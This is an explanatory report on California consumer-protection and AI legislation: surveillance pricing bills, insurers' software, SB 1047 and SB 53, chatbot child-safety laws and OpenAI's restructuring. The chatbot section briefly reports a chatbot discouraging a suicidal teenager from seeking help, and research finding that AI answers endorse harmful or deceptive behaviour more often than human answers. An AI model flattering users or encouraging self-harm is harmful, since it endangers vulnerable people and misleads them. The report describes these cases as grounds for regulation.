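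A reporter for the news site SFGate ran a more controlled test, looking up a Manhattan hotel room for a fixed date while varying his browser, operating system, cookies and apparent location. When he appeared to be in Phoenix or Kansas City instead of the Bay Area, the price fell by more than $200 a night in one case and more than $511 in another.

The FTC had better access than either of them because it could subpoena companies. In January 2025, its staff reported that firms selling pricing tools had at least 250 clients, and that the tools could use a shopper's location, demographics and mouse movements. This showed that companies were selling and using the technology, but not how many of the clients charged some customers more because of it. The Trump administration's FTC then ended the study.

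Shoppers don't necessarily lose when companies use personal data to set prices. If several sellers have the same data and compete hard, they may undercut one another for each customer. If one seller has few rivals, or knows much more than they do, it can charge each customer close to the most that person would pay. The Assembly committee considered the second outcome a real danger because small firms can't afford the data.

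The data may also be wrong. Kloczko asked large data brokers for his own files and received hundreds of pages of inferences. One broker, Experian, rated him "below average" as an impulse shopper and got his race and income wrong.

### AB 446 and the argument over discounts

Assemblymember Chris Ward, a San Diego Democrat, introduced AB 446 in February 2025. Consumer Watchdog's report prompted the bill, according to Privacy Daily's *California Assembly Committee Advances Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2025). The group co-sponsored it with Consumer Reports and the United Food and Commercial Workers, a grocery workers' union. The report had proposed that companies disclose their use of personal data and offer a "standard price" calculated without it, but the bill went further and banned surveillance pricing.

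The bill prohibited sellers from setting a customised price for a person or group based even partly on information gathered through "electronic surveillance technology", such as device tracking or cameras. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance pricing* (2025) set out the exceptions. Sellers could still charge people more if they cost more to serve. They could also give discounts to broad groups such as students and veterans, to members of loyalty schemes, and to anyone who met published criteria, such as joining a mailing list. Insurers were exempt, as were decisions based on credit reports. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $12,500, tripled if intentional.

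Business groups said the bill would end ordinary discounts. They gave the example of a supermarket that checks last October's total sales of pumpkin pie mix before deciding whether to hold a sale. The bill did cover aggregate data, which was careless drafting, but it probably would not have banned this sale, because a discount open to everyone is not a customised price. Their objection about lawsuits was stronger, since any customer could have sued for penalties and a shop might have dropped a legal discount to avoid the risk.

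Ward conceded both points in July. He removed aggregate data and left penalties to public prosecutors, so that customers could sue only to stop a violation. He also allowed discounts in return for information that a customer knowingly provided for that purpose.

The bill had passed the Assembly by 47 votes to 20, but the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to grocery stores. Ward (2025), in *Assemblymember Ward's "Surveillance Pricing" Bill (AB 446) to become a Two Year Bill*, blamed both opponents' misinformation and the committee's amendments, and said he would not advance "watered-down half measures". Consumer Watchdog also accused opponents of misinformation in *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, complaining that paid advertisements ignored the exceptions for discounts.

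### The second attempt, in 2026

Ward later introduced another bill, AB 2564. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) listed Consumer Watchdog as a sponsor alongside Consumer Reports and TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and economic fairness. The privacy committee's analysis three weeks earlier had listed only the other two. Consumer Watchdog publicly backed the bill, but in its own later account it claims to have co-sponsored only AB 446.

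The new bill applied only to retailers and goods, whereas AB 446 had also covered services. The judiciary committee thought the new wording might make little practical difference, but it would have mattered a great deal to the group's case, because many of its examples were services such as rides, hotel rooms and tutoring. The bill would still have covered Target's television. It also treated random price variations between online shoppers as surveillance pricing, so a customer would not have had to prove why two prices differed, which the group had been unable to do with Uber and Lyft.

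By August the list of permitted discounts had grown. According to CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026), a retailer could offer a lower price to first-time visitors, lapsed members, people who had left an item in an online basket, or people who had bought a related item. It could not combine any of these facts with other personal data, and it had to treat everyone in the same position equally. The bill no longer had its own penalties, presumably leaving enforcement to existing consumer law.

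The California Retailers Association still warned that the bill endangered "individualized discounts" and rewards programmes. In Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear Mongering*, Kloczko called the idea that people would lose discounts "simply inaccurate". That was true of student discounts, loyalty cards and 20%-off sales. But a supermarket that uses each member's purchases, address and spending to set a different coupon would have had to stop, and some of those members do pay less because of these coupons, so they would have lost a discount. The bill's supporters could fairly say that it was meant to stop this practice, because a shop that can tailor a discount can also raise the starting price.

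The Assembly passed AB 2564 by 42 votes to 21 in May, and the Senate passed it by 22 to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly did not vote on the Senate's changes by the midnight deadline, so the bill did not reach Newsom. Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* reported that Maryland had enacted the first state ban in April, for grocery stores only, and that activists there complained of large loopholes. The retailers' association says it would accept a law against using personal data to raise prices, and wants that to be the starting point in the session that opens on 7 December 2026. Legislators would then have to define what counts as a price increase when the shop also sets the regular price.

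### Insurers' software

Neither of Ward's bills would have applied to insurance, where Proposition 103 already forbids some of the same conduct. Insurers have used customer data to estimate who will accept a higher premium, a practice known as price optimisation. Consumer Watchdog intervened in a case against Farmers and found that the company had overcharged long-standing customers by 4% to 13%, a total of $26 million to $29 million a year. The case ended in a settlement. The group also calculated that Allstate overcharged its best California customers by about $1.03 billion between 2012 and 2021. These are the group's own figures, but they rest on much more evidence than its ride-hailing tests did, because an intervenor can demand an insurer's records.

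After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the group turned to the software that home insurers use. When an owner buys a policy, one program typically estimates what the house would cost to rebuild. If the estimate is too low, the owner buys too little coverage and may not find out until the house has burned down. Another program prices repairs after a claim, and if it uses lower prices than local builders charge, the insurer's offer won't pay for the work.

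Consumer Watchdog published its findings in a three-part series that ended in January 2026. In October 2025 *Smoke & Mirrors* described little-known subcontractors and technology that the group said helped insurers delay, underpay or deny claims. The subcontractors included firms that test homes for smoke damage. In November the group alleged that hidden algorithms and AI at the largest home insurers were leaving many homeowners underinsured, underpaid or without cover.

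The mechanism is plausible, but software is only one possible cause. Building costs jump when thousands of people rebuild at once, and some owners choose less cover to save money. Insurers generally answer that their estimate is a starting point and the customer chooses the limit, which is a weak defence if the customer has no other figure. Survivors with bad experiences are the most likely to come forward, so we can't tell from their accounts how often the software is wrong. A fair test would compare its estimates with actual rebuilding costs for a representative set of homes, adjusting for the rise in prices after the fires.

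Because the CPPA dropped insurance from its rules, those rules give homeowners no right to opt out of these programs or learn how they work. That leaves the matter largely to the insurance commissioner.

### Health-insurance denials

The CPPA's rules still covered health care, but TechEquity warned the agency that insurers could avoid the rules by hiring doctors to approve what an algorithm had already decided. Consumer Watchdog relayed the warning in its account of the July 2025 vote and cited a news report that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment, but a denial could still leave a patient with the bill.

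California already had a law on this, SB 1120, which Newsom signed in September 2024. It allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Insurers may use AI in the process, but it can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Requiring a clinician would not by itself have stopped what Cigna reportedly did, since doctors signed those denials, but requiring them to consider each patient's history might have, because no one can do that in 1.2 seconds.

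## Frontier AI, chatbots and OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI, along with the driverless car and truck bills. Kloczko wrote that the SB 1047 veto "stings the most". The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks, add reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

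Consumer Watchdog wrote a letter supporting the bill. The group's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature* argued that nobody had required companies like Facebook to show that their products were safe, and that the public had suffered as a result. The group also said the bill largely repeated what AI developers had promised voluntarily, and was "calling their bluff". This was a good argument for a law, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. But the group understated how much the bill would have changed, since it would also have let the attorney general sue developers, which none of them had agreed to.

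### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Kloczko, writing for Consumer Watchdog, blamed lobbying, saying Newsom had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". He said those three companies, two investment firms and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had lobbied the governor to kill the bill. He was wrong about Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and, after Wiener made many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

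Newsom gave other reasons, complaining that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and asked a panel of experts to advise him. Kloczko dismissed the panel as a professor who had opposed the bill and had her own AI start-up. That description fit Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, but she was one of three people leading the panel.

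The panel reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, as Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of developers:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
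|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable safeguards | Developer must publish its own plan and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
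| Outside audits | Required | Not required |

A developer's plan under SB 53 might set a point at which a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the developer will then add. The state can fine the developer for ignoring its plan, but not for setting the point too high. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's requirements. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

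SB 53 suggests that Newsom's request for evidence was sincere, but it casts doubt on his complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models, since SB 53 also leaves them out and he signed it. He more likely objected to the duties SB 1047 imposed, as did most of the companies.

Legislators also addressed companies' concerns about SB 53 by dropping audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalise what leading developers already did. The law may therefore change little at companies that are already careful, but it makes it harder for them to drop their safety practices.

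Consumer Watchdog is not among the supporters of SB 53 listed in the committee's July and September 2025 analyses.

### The browser privacy signal

Newsom also vetoed AB 3048, which would have required all browsers to offer a signal that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share their personal data. Businesses in California must honour this signal, but without it people usually have to opt out with each business separately. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox offered the signal in 2024, but Chrome, Safari and Edge, which had nearly 90% of users, did not. The CPPA sponsored the bill. Consumer Watchdog, which had found that fewer than 1% of Californians used their privacy rights with the major data brokers, supported it.

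In Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom’s Veto of Bill Allowing Consumers to Globally Opt Out*, Kloczko attacked the governor's statement that most browsers already had the opt-out option or accepted a plug-in with it. He was right that this was little evidence about the browsers most people use. But he left out Newsom's main objection, that the bill also applied to mobile phone operating systems. Newsom thought the developers of those systems should settle such design questions before regulators did.

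In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which requires browsers to offer the signal from 1 January 2027. Californians will get most of what the group wanted on the web, but the law leaves out mobile operating systems, so it does not require phones to send the signal from other apps. If Newsom's remark about plug-ins had been the real reason for the veto, it would have applied equally to AB 566.

The group's evidence that companies swayed Newsom was mostly that he had vetoed bills they opposed. TechNet had opposed five of the bills he vetoed in 2024, and the Chamber of Commerce four. A group funded by Amazon and Google had also lobbied his office against AB 3048. But a list of vetoes leaves out the bills he signed over industry objections, as he later did with SB 53. He still vetoed six major technology bills in 2025 that would have increased protections, according to *California Tech Legislation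 Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025). Companies probably did influence him, but they were better at weakening bills than at stopping them.

Consumer Watchdog had more direct evidence of influence in the legislature. AB 1949 would have required consent before businesses collected children's data. After the Chamber of Commerce and others objected, its author limited the bill to cases where a business actually knew that the user was a minor. AB 2930 would have required companies to check automated decision systems for discrimination. Some of its wording resembled a model bill circulated by Workday, which sells hiring software. A Workday lobbyist said in the author's press release that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

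### Chatbots and children

Companion chatbots became the legislature's next big AI issue. The April and June committee analyses of SB 1119, the main 2026 bill, do not list Consumer Watchdog as a supporter. Its position on the two 2025 bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, is unclear.

Legislators were responding to lawsuits and news reports about children who had come to harm. In one case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after a chatbot discouraged him from seeking help. Such cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm, but experiments have also examined one likely cause, chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Stanford researchers found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

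SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

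Late amendments replaced outside audits with the companies' own reports, and some supporters withdrew, according to the California Legislature. Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, praised it.

Common Sense Media had sponsored the stricter AB 1064, which nearly 70 organisations urged Newsom to sign. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right about the effect, since developers can make such conduct rare but can't rule it out. The bill's supporters could reply that a product with that flaw should not be offered to children.

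Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with new restrictions, and OpenAI proposed one that mostly repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Each measure provided that the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, prohibited advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them.

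Other child-safety advocates objected that rules approved by voters would be hard to change. One told LAist that a ballot measure could serve as a bargaining tool in the legislature. Consumer Watchdog had used one that way in 2003, over financial privacy. OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped the measure, and legislators used its framework for SB 1119.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The bill avoids the main problem he saw in AB 1064 by regulating how chatbots treat children instead of requiring proof that they can't misbehave. In the version before the Assembly in July, companies had to assess the risks to children and reduce them. By default, a child could use a chatbot for up to two hours a day, and the company had to delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. If a linked account showed a substantial risk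 of serious harm, the company had to alert the parent within 12 hours. Chatbots could not claim to be conscious or flatter children enough to impair their judgment. The bill also brought back independent audits, but the reports would go to the attorney general, not the public.

A start-up trade group argued that California should first see how SB 243 worked, since companies' first reports under it were not due until July 2027. But those reports cover suicide prevention, so they would include little about flattery or emotional dependence. The group's objection to audits was stronger, because few firms are qualified to do them and the fees would be much harder for a start-up to pay than for a large company.

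The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego initially opposed SB 1119 as too weak, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. By June it was willing to support the bill with amendments. The bill may also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts have blocked an earlier California law on children's online safety because it regulated protected speech, but the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) concluded that the new bill's required notices would probably survive.

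### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could also override California's AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a national law to replace them. He said the national law should not override state rules on child safety, which would leave SB 1119 better protected than SB 53.

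OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted nationwide rules instead of "a patchwork of state or local regulations". Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported SB 53 because it did not think California should wait for them. Consumer Watchdog's position on these proposals is unclear. In 2017 it opposed preemption of driverless-car rules because there were no federal rules to replace them, an objection that also applied to the 2025 moratorium.

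### OpenAI's restructuring

Consumer Watchdog's part in the dispute over OpenAI's conversion was minor or undocumented. Public Citizen led the early challenge, asking Attorney General Rob Bonta in January 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status (Insurance Journal, 2024). In April 2025 more than fifty nonprofits, foundations and unions petitioned him to act. TechEquity and a California Teamsters council signed, but Consumer Watchdog did not.

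The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rested on the law of charitable trusts. OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 and "irrevocably dedicated" its property to developing AI for the public's benefit. In 2019 it moved its staff and technology into a for-profit company that the charity controlled, and in December 2024 it proposed to end that control. The petitioners argued that this would give investors what belonged to the public. They wanted Bonta to stop the plan and transfer the charity's assets to independent nonprofits. They valued those assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors had bid.

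Their precedent came from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies. Regulators made them give the value of their charitable assets to new foundations. Blue Cross of California's conversion put about $3 billion into two foundations. One of them, the California Endowment, signed the OpenAI petition. The precedent supports a claim for money, but OpenAI's charity also existed to make AI safe, and giving up control of the company for money could have made that harder.

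In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its 2024 plan to end the charity's control of the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, pointed out that under that plan the charity would have run separate charitable programmes. In October 2025 Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. A safety committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before reducing the foundation's powers.

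Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, objected in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that the foundation would remain at the company's "beck and call". The foundation has real legal powers, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so using those powers would mostly have meant overruling their own decisions. The petitioners did not get the independent charity they wanted, and in 2026 their coalition called on Bonta to reopen the agreement. He and Delaware's attorney general had reserved the right to go to court over disputes about its conditions.
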